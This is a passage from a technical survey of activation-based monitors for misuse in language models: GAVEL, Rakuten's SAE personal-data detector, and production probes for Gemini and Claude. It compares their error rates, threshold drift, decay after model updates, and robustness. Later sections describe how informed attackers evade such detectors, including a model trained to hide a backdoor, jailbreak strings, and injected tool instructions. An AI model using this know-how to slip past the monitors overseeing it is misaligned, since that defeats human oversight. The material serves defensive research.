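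GAVEL can also score a rule by the geometric mean of its elements' probabilities, which lets developers adjust how easily the rule fires. If a rule requires two elements with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, its score is √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6.

Rozenfeld and colleagues tested detection of nine kinds of misuse on Mistral-7B, including phishing, racist content and romance scams. The harmless test conversations covered closely related subjects. The table shows averages over the nine kinds. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of misuse caught and the share of harmless conversations accepted.

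| Detector | AUROC | Balanced accuracy | Harmless conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAVEL | 0.99 | 0.96 | Under 1% |
| Classifier for the nine kinds of misuse, using activations | 0.97 | 0.92 | 7% |
| Llama Guard 4, using text | 0.87 | 0.93 | 3% |
| OpenAI's moderation service, using text | 0.69 | 0.69 | Under 1% |
| CAST, using one direction in the activations | 0.68 | 0.59 | 60% |

The activation classifier is the most informative comparison for GAVEL because both learned from the model's attention outputs. The classifier flagged 35% of the harmless conversations related to phishing, while GAVEL flagged almost none, so dividing a broad category into elements seems to help. Both systems start from graded activations, so this comparison is not evidence that binary values are better than graded ones. The text services were at a disadvantage because their developers did not build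 them for some of these categories.

The test conditions favoured GAVEL. GPT-4.1 wrote both its training examples and the test conversations, and the researchers wrote rules for the same nine kinds of misuse they tested. With 500 harmless conversations per category, even zero false alarms is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of about 0.6%. In a separate comparison of which activations to use, the version they chose flagged 14% of harmless conversations in the e-commerce category and 9% in the racism category.

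Among more general conversations, GAVEL flagged 8.8% of those in the UltraChat collection and 0.8% of those in DialogueSum. At the higher rate, a million harmless conversations would produce 88,000 false alarms. Broad rules, such as the one for elections, may contribute to these false alarms. GAVEL would therefore work better as a filter before a more careful check than as an automatic block.

GAVEL added only 0.21 milliseconds to the 31.8 that Mistral-7B needed for each token. GPT-4 detected undisguised misuse about as well when the researchers told it what to look for, but running a second large model takes far more computation. Although GAVEL's training examples were in English, it caught between 86% and 98% of misuse in four categories in Spanish and Mandarin.

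### Finding personal data at Rakuten

In 2025, Rakuten, a Japanese technology company, deployed a monitor that uses SAE features to help remove personal data from messages to its AI agents before processing them further. Rakuten developed the system with Goodfire, an interpretability company, which describes it in *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten*. The results come from the two companies themselves.

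The monitor runs each message through Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller model that runs alongside the one answering the user. A sparse autoencoder turns the activations in a middle layer into 32,768 features. A random forest then uses the feature values to classify each token as part of a name, an address, a phone number, an email address or none of these.

For privacy reasons, the companies trained the classifier only on artificial messages. On real English and Japanese messages, it found more of the personal data than probes on raw activations did, including attention probes. DeBERTa, a small language model fine-tuned for the task, did as well as the classifier at marking the exact boundaries of each item, and better when marking half of an item was enough.

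The SAE probe's advantage over dense probes differs from what Kantamneni and colleagues found in research comparisons. Goodfire suggests several reasons, including the large difference between the artificial and real data, the smaller SAE, and the need to classify individual tokens. Language may also matter, because the SAE probe had no advantage on English alone.

Asking larger language models, such as GPT-5 Mini and Claude Opus 4.1, to find the personal data cost 10 to 500 times as much as using the monitor. Most of this saving comes from using a small model, so a dense probe on Llama would cost about the same as the monitor. When the companies asked Llama itself to find the data, its F1 score was 51%, compared with 96% for the SAE probe.

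This monitor uses how strongly each feature fires, rather than only which features fire. Each tree in its random forest compares these strengths with learned cut-off points, so the monitor can distinguish several levels. Retraining the monitor with every active feature set to one would show how much these levels contribute.

### Continuous probes for Gemini and Claude

Google and Anthropic use probes on raw activations. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes developed to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The main difficulty was long inputs, because a harmful request among hundreds of thousands of tokens of ordinary code hardly changes an average over all tokens.

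They therefore divided the text into overlapping windows of ten tokens and used the highest window score:

score = max_t (Σ α_j v_j / Σ α_j), with j running from t − 9 to t.

Here v_j is the evidence of an attack at token j and α_j is its learned weight. The table compares this probe with simpler ones and with a language model that reads the prompt.

| Monitor | Ordinary short prompts flagged | Ordinary long prompts flagged | Harmless security questions flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed |
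|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 1.05% | 0.5% | 11.4% | 13.7% | 99.1% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 0.0% | 10.1% | 10.0% | 87.9% |
| Window probe | 0.7% | 1.2% | 6.7% | 8.6% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 0.7% | 14.1% | 8.6% | 6.1% |

Taking a maximum can cause the opposite problem, false alarms. One probe that used the highest single-token values missed no long attacks but flagged 82% of ordinary long prompts, because each additional token is another chance for a false alarm. GAVEL may have a similar weakness in long conversations, since it counts an element as present if that element crosses its threshold anywhere.

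When choosing thresholds, Kramár and colleagues weighted false alarms on ordinary prompts ten times as heavily as missed attacks. A false alarm rate of 0.7% still means about 7,000 false alarms per million harmless prompts. They reduced errors by sending only prompts with uncertain probe scores to Gemini 2.5 Flash. When Flash checked about 8% of prompts, the probe and Flash together had a lower weighted error than either alone, though the uncertainty ranges were wide. One combination did better than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost.

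Google has deployed misuse probes informed by this research in user-facing versions of Gemini. The error rates above were measured on test collections, not on the deployed system.

Anthropic's system also combines a cheap filter with a more expensive check. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a linear probe that reads all the layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 while the model writes. It smooths its scores over neighbouring tokens so that one isolated spike does not trigger it. If the score passes a threshold, a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 examines the prompt and answer together. The final score is

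z = 0.55 z_probe + 0.45 z_classifier.

In a month-long test on real traffic, from December 2025 to January 2026, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the larger classifier, and the full system refused 0.05%. At those rates, a million exchanges would lead to about 55,000 further checks and 500 refusals. If the 55,000 included 90 of the 100 misuse attempts in the earlier example, the share of misuse would rise from 0.01% to 0.16%, making the next decision easier. A false-alarm rate of about 5% would be far too high for a monitor that refuses requests directly, but it is acceptable for one that only selects exchanges for further checks.

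The table compares this system with earlier versions. The exchange classifier examines every prompt and answer together.

| System | Relative computing cost | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports about 1% added computation, compared with 23.7% for the original system, and a refusal rate of 0.05%, compared with 0.38%. But the previous-generation version in the table already refused only 0.073%, so most of the drop in refusals probably did not come from the probe. The probe's clearest benefit is that it adds little computation. Refusal rates do not show how many attacks got through, since nobody knows how many there were in real traffic. Anthropic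 measured that risk separately by paying people to attack the system.

Rakuten, Google and Anthropic all use graded values, and no known production monitor uses firing patterns alone. One may exist, because companies do not publish every detail of their safeguards.

### Thresholds on new data

A threshold that works on one collection of prompts can fail on another even if the monitor still ranks prompts fairly well. In October 2026, Tsatsos tested this on four models with probes for harmful requests (*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*). The training prompts came from XSTest, in which safe and unsafe prompts share alarming words, such as "kill a Python process" and "kill a person". The new prompts came from OR-Bench, whose harmless prompts also sound harmful, and from Alpaca.

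With the probes' default threshold, the four models gave these results.

| Prompts | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| Harmful prompts from OR-Bench | 59–81% |
| Harmless prompts that sound harmful | 29–42% |
| Everyday instructions from Alpaca | 0–3% |

The low rate on everyday instructions would be falsely reassuring in a test that left out harmful-sounding ones. When Tsatsos set the threshold to catch 90% of the unsafe XSTest prompts, it caught only 19% to 34% of the harmful OR-Bench prompts, because these generally scored lower.

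The probes' AUROC also fell, from 0.88–0.93 on XSTest to 0.67–0.84 on OR-Bench. A text-only classifier scored 0.73 and 0.64, respectively. The probes had therefore learned more than wording, but they partly detected the appearance of harm.

Gao found a similar problem with an AI agent that received an attacker's instructions hidden in the results of its tools. A monitor predicted whether the agent would carry them out with an AUROC of 0.92 on single attempts. Gao then gave the agent ten attempts at each task and set the threshold to limit false alarms to 5% of tasks. The monitor caught none of the 38 tasks in which the agent obeyed at least once. Two other monitors, with thresholds meant to limit false alarms to 10%, raised them on 19% and 20% of tasks. The samples are small, but the results show that a developer needs to test the threshold at the level at which alarms will be raised in use,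 such as the whole task.

Detectors that use firing patterns also have this difficulty. The designer may have to choose one threshold for deciding when each unit is on and another for the final score, and either threshold may be wrong for new data.

### When the model changes

Updating a model can also make its monitor unreliable. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained linear probes on two models and applied them unchanged after 12 kinds of update. Quantisation, which stores the model's weights with fewer bits, lowered the probes' AUROC by at least 0.05 in 1% to 3% of cases, while fine-tuning did so in 43% to 54%. The table shows each monitor's results across all the updates.

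| Monitor | Median change in AUROC | Median change in detection at 1% false alarms | Cases with an AUROC loss of at least 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | −0.024 | −10.0 points | 36% |
| High-stakes situations | −0.014 | −11.7 points | 21% |
| Personal data | −0.089 | −6.7 points | 57% |
| Unsafe prompts from XSTest | −0.005 | −3.3 points | 8% |

When AUROC falls slightly, the detection rate can fall much more at the low false-alarm rates that deployment requires. Personal-data probes lost the most AUROC, perhaps partly because some updates directly retrained how the models handle such data.

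Tsatsos reports more stable probes. When probes from the base models were run on instruction-tuned versions and on versions trained to imitate a stronger reasoning model, their AUROC on XSTest changed by between −0.011 and +0.027. This is consistent with Duan's results, in which the XSTest monitor was the most stable. But the share of harmless but harmful-sounding prompts that the probes flagged rose from 29–42% on the base models to 38–68% on the reasoning models, an increase that the AUROC alone would not have revealed.

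Fine-tuning usually moves the useful information in the activations rather than destroying it. In a sample of cases, new probes trained on the updated models recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. Duan also repaired the old probes without labels, by running the same prompts through both versions of the model and learning to map the new activations to the old ones. This recovered at least half of the lost AUROC in all 111 cases that needed repair, and most of the reported recoveries were nearly complete.

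Developers can also design a probe to transfer between models. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) replace an input's activations with their angles to the activations of several hundred fixed examples. Each model processes the same examples, so the list of angles has the same length and order in every model. On average, transferred probes kept at least 85% of the margin by which their AUROC exceeded chance (0.5). A probe that scored 0.95 on its original model would score at least 0.88 on the new one if it matched that average.

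Stored SAE features depend on both the SAE and the model, and fine-tuning the model can change them. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) reports that after standard fine-tuning of an image-text model, about 80% of the original SAE's concepts were lost, and its reconstructions were less accurate than using the average activation. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) found a milder effect in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, where fine-tuning on mathematics mainly changed a small subset of features.

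Stored firing patterns can become outdated even if the features keep their meaning. Tsatsos cites research on three families of language models in which features from the base model remained relevant after chat training but fired in different patterns. A developer that has kept its reference texts can rebuild the list of normal patterns by running those texts through the updated model. A detector fitted only to normal text needs no new labels for this, but the developer still has to run new tests to choose a threshold.

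Two of the systems above reduce this work. GAVEL's example sentences and rules are plain text, so developers can reuse them with another model, but they must still record new activations and retrain the detector. Rakuten's monitor reads a separate copy of Llama, so developers can change the model that answers users without affecting the monitor.

### What an alarm tells a reviewer

Reviewers who see many false alarms need to dismiss them quickly. GAVEL shows which rule fired and which tokens activated each element of the rule. In a tax scam, for example, the reviewer might see one passage marked "threaten" and another marked "taxation", then check whether the two are related. Rakuten's monitor marks the words it classifies as a name or an address, and anyone can check these by reading them.

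Anthropic's linear probe produces a score after each token, which can show where suspicion rose but not why. An alarm from a nearest-pattern detector would show the reviewer only that an unusual combination of units fired. Seeing the closest stored example may help, but the reviewer still has to work out whether the difference between it and the new pattern matters.

An element's name can also mislead. The label "threaten" describes the training examples, but the detector may respond to something else they had in common. An alarm also doesn't prove hidden intent. Gao points out that a fixed model computes its activations from its input, so they contain no information about an outcome beyond what the input contains. A reviewer who can see everything the model read therefore has, in principle, all the evidence the probe used, though the probe may detect it much faster.

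## Robustness and evasion of binary and continuous detectors

Robustness can mean three things for a detector. Stability means that harmless changes, such as a slightly brighter image or a synonym, do not affect whether the input is flagged. Reliability under distribution shift means that error rates stay acceptable when ordinary inputs change, for example when users start pasting requests into a template. Resistance means that the detector still works against someone who knows about it and is trying to avoid an alarm.

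A detector that is stable under random noise may offer no resistance to an attacker. Suppose one in a million small changes to a harmful input would hide it from the detector. Random noise will almost never produce such a change, but an attacker needs to find only one to evade the detector.

### How far an input can move before its code changes

A neuron in the first layer computes the sum h = w · x + b. Adding a change δ to the input adds w · δ to this sum, which is at most ‖w‖ ‖δ‖ in size, where ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. The bit flips only if the sum reaches or crosses zero, so it cannot flip while

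‖δ‖ < |w · x + b| / ‖w‖.

The right-hand side is the distance from the input to the neuron's boundary. In the earlier three-neuron layer, the input (3, 3) is at distances 3, 3 and 2.83 from the three boundaries, so any change shorter than 2.83 leaves its code at 111. The input (1.05, 1) is 0.035 from the third boundary, which is why a step of 0.1 changed its code.

Suppose a training input lies at distances of 0.02, 0.1, 0.4, 0.9 and 1.5 from the boundaries of five neurons. A change of length 0.15 can cross only the two nearest boundaries, so at most two bits flip. A detector that stores this input's code and tolerates two differing bits will not raise a false alarm after any change of that size. The table gives the guarantee for each tolerance.

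| Differing bits tolerated | No false alarm if the change is shorter than |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 1.5 |

The guarantee is weaker for an input whose code is not stored. If the code already differs from the nearest stored code in one bit, a tolerance of two allows only one flip. With the same five distances, the guarantee falls from 0.4 to 0.1.

These figures are for the worst possible change, and random noise has a much smaller effect. In an image with 784 pixels, a random change of length 0.15 typically moves the input about 0.15/√784, or 0.005, towards or away from any one boundary. The nearest boundary, at 0.02, is almost four times as far away, so random noise would rarely flip even one bit. A carefully chosen change of the same length could flip two. Tests with random noise therefore measure a detector's stability but cannot show that it resists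 deliberate evasion.

The bound also restricts attackers. If an anomalous input's code differs from every stored code in at least ten bits, a detector with a tolerance of two bits accepts it only after the attacker flips at least eight. This helps against adversarial images but hardly helps against jailbreaks, which don't have to stay close to an original input.

A linear probe has the same kind of bound. If its score is s(x) = v · x + c and its alarm threshold is t, the verdict cannot change while

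‖δ‖ < |s(x) − t| / ‖v‖.

*Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (Steunou, Druilhe and Saue, 2025) proves the equivalent result for a linear classifier that first projects the input onto fewer dimensions. If the score is 0.6 from the threshold and v has length 2, no change shorter than 0.3 can alter the probe's decision. The five-bit code is less stable than the probe with a tolerance of one and more stable with a tolerance of two, so neither kind of detector is more stable in general. However, harmless changes in many more directions can flip a bit in a code, because it has one boundary per neuron, while a probe has only one and is unaffected by changes parallel to it.

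### Deeper layers and top-k features

For a neuron in a deeper layer, the bound applies to the change in that layer's input, which may be much larger than the change in the original input. If the earlier layers can stretch a change by a factor of up to L, the guarantee shrinks by the same factor. With three earlier layers that can each triple a change, L is 27, and a distance of 0.4 guarantees stability only for changes of up to about 0.015 in the original input. The real limit is usually higher, because few changes are stretched by the maximum in every layer. The guarantee for probes that read a late layer shrinks in the same way. Cheng's provably robust monitor instead calculates each neuron's possible range around every training image, which rules out false alarms but not evasion.

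Text adds another difficulty because the smallest possible edit may replace a whole token, which can change the activations by far more than any useful bound.

A feature in a TopK sparse autoencoder has no fixed boundary at all, because its place depends on its competitors. Suppose four features have scores of 5, 3, 2.9 and 1, and K is 2. The first two are on. If the third score rises to 3.1, the third feature replaces the second, whose own score has not changed, and two bits flip. With a fixed threshold of 2, the first three features would have been on before and after, and no bit would have flipped. The order of two features with scores a_i > a_j is safe only while

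‖δ‖ < (a_i − a_j) / ‖w_i − w_j‖,

where δ is now the change in the activations that the SAE reads. The limit can be tiny even when both scores are high.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, trained TopK SAEs on GPT-2, a small early language model, and checked which of a text's active features stayed on after paraphrasing. Paraphrasing turned off 94.1% of the features closest to the cutoff, but only 0.6% of those farthest from it.

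Rare features, which were on for between 0.5% and 5% of inputs, suffered most, and a larger K made them less stable.

| K | Chance that a rare feature stays on |
|---|---|
| 32 | 64.5% |
| 64 | 59.1% |
| 128 | 49.7% |

The total number of features in the SAE made little difference. Features that were on at least half the time stayed on in more than 95% of cases, but they are of little use for detecting something unusual. Raising K also made the reconstruction more accurate, so an SAE chosen for its accuracy may be a poor source of stable bits.

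The problem is more severe in some models than in others. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, rare features stayed on about 93% of the time even with K = 128. Huang and colleagues also trained SAEs so that the features active on a text would still rank above their competitors on a paraphrase of it. On new texts, this training raised the figure for GPT-2 from 46.7% to 55.5%. It helped slightly on Qwen and not at all on Gemma 2 9B.

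### Small changes to text and images

In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) directly compared harmless and hostile changes to a single token in short texts. They recorded what share of the most active SAE features remained among the most active after each change, using Llama 3 8B and two sizes of Gemma 2. The Jaccard similarities in the table follow from these shares because the compared sets are the same size.

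| Change to one token | Features kept | Jaccard similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Synonym | 66–73% | 0.5–0.6 |
| Chosen to disrupt the features | Roughly 20–30% | 0.1–0.2 |

A detector that compares whole feature sets would need a loose threshold to accept synonyms, which would make hostile changes hard to reject. In a separate test, changing one token made a text's features resemble those of an unrelated text. The highest overlap was only about 15 percentage points below the overlap that remains after a synonym is substituted. Most of the texts had between 5 and 30 tokens, so a single token should matter less in a long document.

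Swapping in synonyms replaced about 30% of the set of active features but flipped none of the individual features that Li and colleagues tracked. This is probably because they tracked each text's strongest and weakest features, which are farthest from the cutoff. Huang and colleagues found a pattern consistent with this. A detector that relies on a few strong features could therefore be much more stable than one that compares whole sets. It would not necessarily resist attacks better, because hostile changes switched off about 90% of the features they targeted.

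The same hostile texts barely affected dense probes, which Li and colleagues trained on raw activations to recognise properties such as harmful intent or positive sentiment. The share of cases the probes missed rose by 0 to 4.5 percentage points. The activations had evidently kept information that was no longer visible in the feature sets. But the changes to the texts were aimed at the SAE features, so the result does not show how well the probes would work against changes aimed at the probes themselves.

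Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison on the vision part of a CLIP model in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. They compared the SAE features active on 10,000 successfully attacked images with those active on the originals. They did the same for images with random noise, a useful control because it separates resistance from stability. They describe this analysis as preliminary and show the overlaps only in graphs, without averages to compare with the figures for text.

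In a related test, they replaced one layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction. With the reconstruction at layer 2, 5 or 8, the classifier still misclassified 98% to 99% of the adversarial images, so the features had preserved what the attack changed. A detector that reads those features could therefore look for that change. But the reconstruction uses how strongly each feature fires, and the change might not be visible in a record of only which features fire.

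A network that represents more concepts than it has dimensions must give some of them overlapping directions, so changing one feature disturbs others. Stevinson and colleagues argue that attacks exploit these overlaps and so activate features in combinations that natural images do not produce. If they are right, detectors that compare combinations of features should do better than those that check each feature separately, but the researchers did not build a detector to test this.

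### When ordinary inputs change

Unlike noise, distribution shift can push many inputs in the same direction. Mei and Ma (2026) studied this in *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, using 1,000 short prompts and 27 SAEs from eight language models. They made local edits, such as adding punctuation or replacing a word, and larger changes that kept the original request but added an unrelated sentence, a competing task, an instruction or a label such as "Prompt:". They always read the features at the same word of the original request.

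Added context and labels had a larger effect than local edits in all 27 SAEs. On average, they changed the most consistently responsive features about three times as much, and they also changed the set of active features more. In the Pythia models, blocking attention from the word to the added text removed more than 90% of the effect of unrelated sentences and competing tasks. A feature's value therefore depends on the surrounding text as well as on the word where the detector reads it.

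When Mei and Ma tried new variants of the same kind of change, the selected features again moved in the expected direction 95% of the time. If a company adds a new template to its application, the features of all its users' prompts may shift, and false alarms could rise for everyone at once. A simple precaution would be to include the template in the reference data beforehand.

Mei and Ma then applied similar changes to harmful and harmless prompts and classified them with linear probes that read the strengths of SAE features. They tried to predict which correctly classified prompts the probe would misclassify in at least two of ten altered versions. The original prompt's distance from the threshold predicted this with an AUROC of 0.863 on Gemma 3 4B and 0.901 on Llama 3.1 8B. Adding the shifts of the most consistent features raised these figures to 0.935 and 0.958. A small distance from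 the threshold is thus a useful warning sign even where distance gives no strict guarantee, and a developer could send such prompts for a second check.

### A sparse autoencoder inside the model

An SAE can also change what the model computes. In *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders*, Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal (2026) inserted an SAE into a language model so that later layers received its reconstruction instead of the original activations. They then tested jailbreak strings developed on the unmodified model. Without an SAE, these strings worked on 77.3% of harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B. The table shows how often they worked with SAEs of different sparsity in layer 20.

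| Features on at a time | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| 11 | 0.9% |
| 36 | 3.2% |
| 68 | 14.4% |
| 138 | 15.6% |
| 310 | 21.2% |

The sparsest SAE blocked almost all of the old attacks. It was also likely to lose the most information, so some attacks may have failed because the model no longer worked as well. Attackers who prepared for the SAE did better, but across six models, the median success rate of one attack method was 19% against the version with the SAE, compared with 55% against the unmodified model. The position of the SAE also mattered. In layer 5 of Gemma, it stopped nearly all the old attacks, but the model then answered 12.2% of harmful requests that had no jailbreak string.

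These figures measure the model's resistance to attack, because Saiyed and colleagues counted harmful answers and used no detector. An attack might fail because the reconstruction lost some detail it needed, even though the active features looked normal. Another might succeed while activating very unusual features that a detector would have caught. A monitor that only reads the features doesn't change the model, so it could lower the original 77.3% only by raising an alarm. The experiment also provides no evidence for on-off values, because the reconstruction uses graded ones.

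In one of their measurements, the strongest features activated by jailbreak strings from different models had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.36, compared with 0.09 between the strings and random text. If the sets are the same size, two strings shared about half of these features, while a string and a random text shared about a sixth. A detector could look for the shared features. But ordinary prompts would be a better comparison than random text, and the strings were not designed to avoid those features.

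### Does discarding strengths help?

The argument that binary values give an attacker less room to manipulate a network is clearest for pixels. *Exploring the role of Input and Output Layers* (2020) describes a defence that turns every pixel black or white before the image reaches a classifier. The threshold is 128 on a scale from 0 to 255, so slight changes matter only for pixels near 128. If an attacker may change each pixel by up to 8, a pixel with a value of 200 stays white, and changing it doesn't help the attacker. Without this defence, slight changes to every pixel could each have a small effect, and these effects add up.

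This reasoning is less convincing for hidden units. Earlier layers can magnify a small input change before it reaches the hidden units, whose values may also lie close to the threshold. In the largest GPT-2 SAE that Huang and colleagues trained, the gap between the last feature selected and the first one rejected was below 0.01 in 54% of examples. Binarizing pixels also limits what the classifier receives, whereas a detector that binarizes activations leaves the model using their full values. An attacker can therefore use whatever activation strengths the attack needs, as long as the pattern of which units are on passes the detector.

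A binary detector leaves the attacker more room to change activation magnitudes than a monitor that stores value ranges, which can distinguish (30, 30) from (3, 3). But a linear probe, although it is continuous, measures only one direction, so it may constrain an attacker less than a code of several hundred bits does.

Steunou and colleagues argue that sparsity itself reduces an attacker's influence. They compared two ways of compressing images of handwritten digits before classification, one of which computed each compressed value from only about 5% of the pixels. Under a simple attack, the classifier with this sparse compression stayed above 95% accuracy, while the other fell below 80%. This result does not carry over to SAE features, which are sparse in the sense that they are rarely on. Each feature usually depends on all the activations in its layer rather than on a few of them.

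As with SafetyNet, a gradient-based attack on bits may fail even when a successful input exists. Galloway, Taylor and Moussa (2017), in *Attacking Binarized Neural Networks*, examined this in classifiers whose weights and activations are all +1 or −1. They report that these networks were more robust than ordinary ones against some attacks and equally robust in the worst case. But they found that some binary networks had masked gradients, as an earlier defence had, and warn that this creates "a false notion of security". They therefore tested networks without this effect and used attacks that do not need access to the network's internals.

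*ARBiBench* (2023), a later benchmark of binary networks, reports mixed results. Binary networks compared more favourably with ordinary ones when there were fewer images per class and the networks were smaller. They were also more robust to attacks that use only the network's outputs. Hidden gradients alone can't easily explain that advantage, although outputs that rarely change may hinder these attacks too. *ARBiBench* suggests that binary networks base their answers on smaller parts of the image, which an attacker is less likely to find. Both studies tested whole classifiers trained with binary values, so they are only indirect evidence about a detector that converts another network's activations into bits.

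### Attackers who know about the detector

Detectors of both kinds have failed against informed attackers. SafetyNet, which reads quantised activations, accepted nearly all the altered digits in one later test. For continuous detectors, Lyons Keenan and colleagues report results for a language model trained to hide its backdoor from methods that read activations. The table compares these results with those for an ordinary backdoor triggered by a fixed tag.

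| Detector (AUROC) | Fixed tag | Hidden backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.943 | 0.660 |
| Mahalanobis++, a later variant | 0.953 | 0.853 |
| TED | 0.972 | 0.910 |
| Reconstruction error of an autoencoder | 0.956 | 0.365 |

All four detectors did worse on the hidden backdoor, but by very different amounts. The autoencoder's score of 0.365 means it tended to rate triggered prompts as more normal than harmless ones. Three of the four did even worse when the trigger was a biography of a software engineer, although nobody had trained that model to evade them, so a subtle trigger can be as hard to detect as a deliberately hidden one.

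Functional attribution scored 1.000 on the hidden backdoor, but the training was meant to defeat detectors that read activations, so the test did not include an attacker who had prepared for functional attribution. The attacker also controlled the model's training. A company that trains its own model mostly faces attackers who can only write prompts and so have less control over the activations.

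Evasion matters even when an internal detector is only the first stage of a larger system. The production probes at Google and Anthropic help decide which inputs get a closer check, so an input that evades the probe may never reach the stronger classifier.

No known study tests binary and continuous versions of the same detector against the same informed attack. The closest is Lu and colleagues' comparison of SafetyNet with a continuous detector, which did not isolate the effect of using binary values.

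A direct comparison of binary and continuous detectors would use the same units, training data and scoring method for both, and would set their thresholds to the same false-alarm rate. Attackers would have equal time against each detector and equal knowledge of it, and could use methods that need no gradient. Only attacks that still achieve their purpose should count. If 40 of 100 altered prompts still produce a harmful answer and 10 of those 40 avoid an alarm, the detector has missed 25% of the working attacks.
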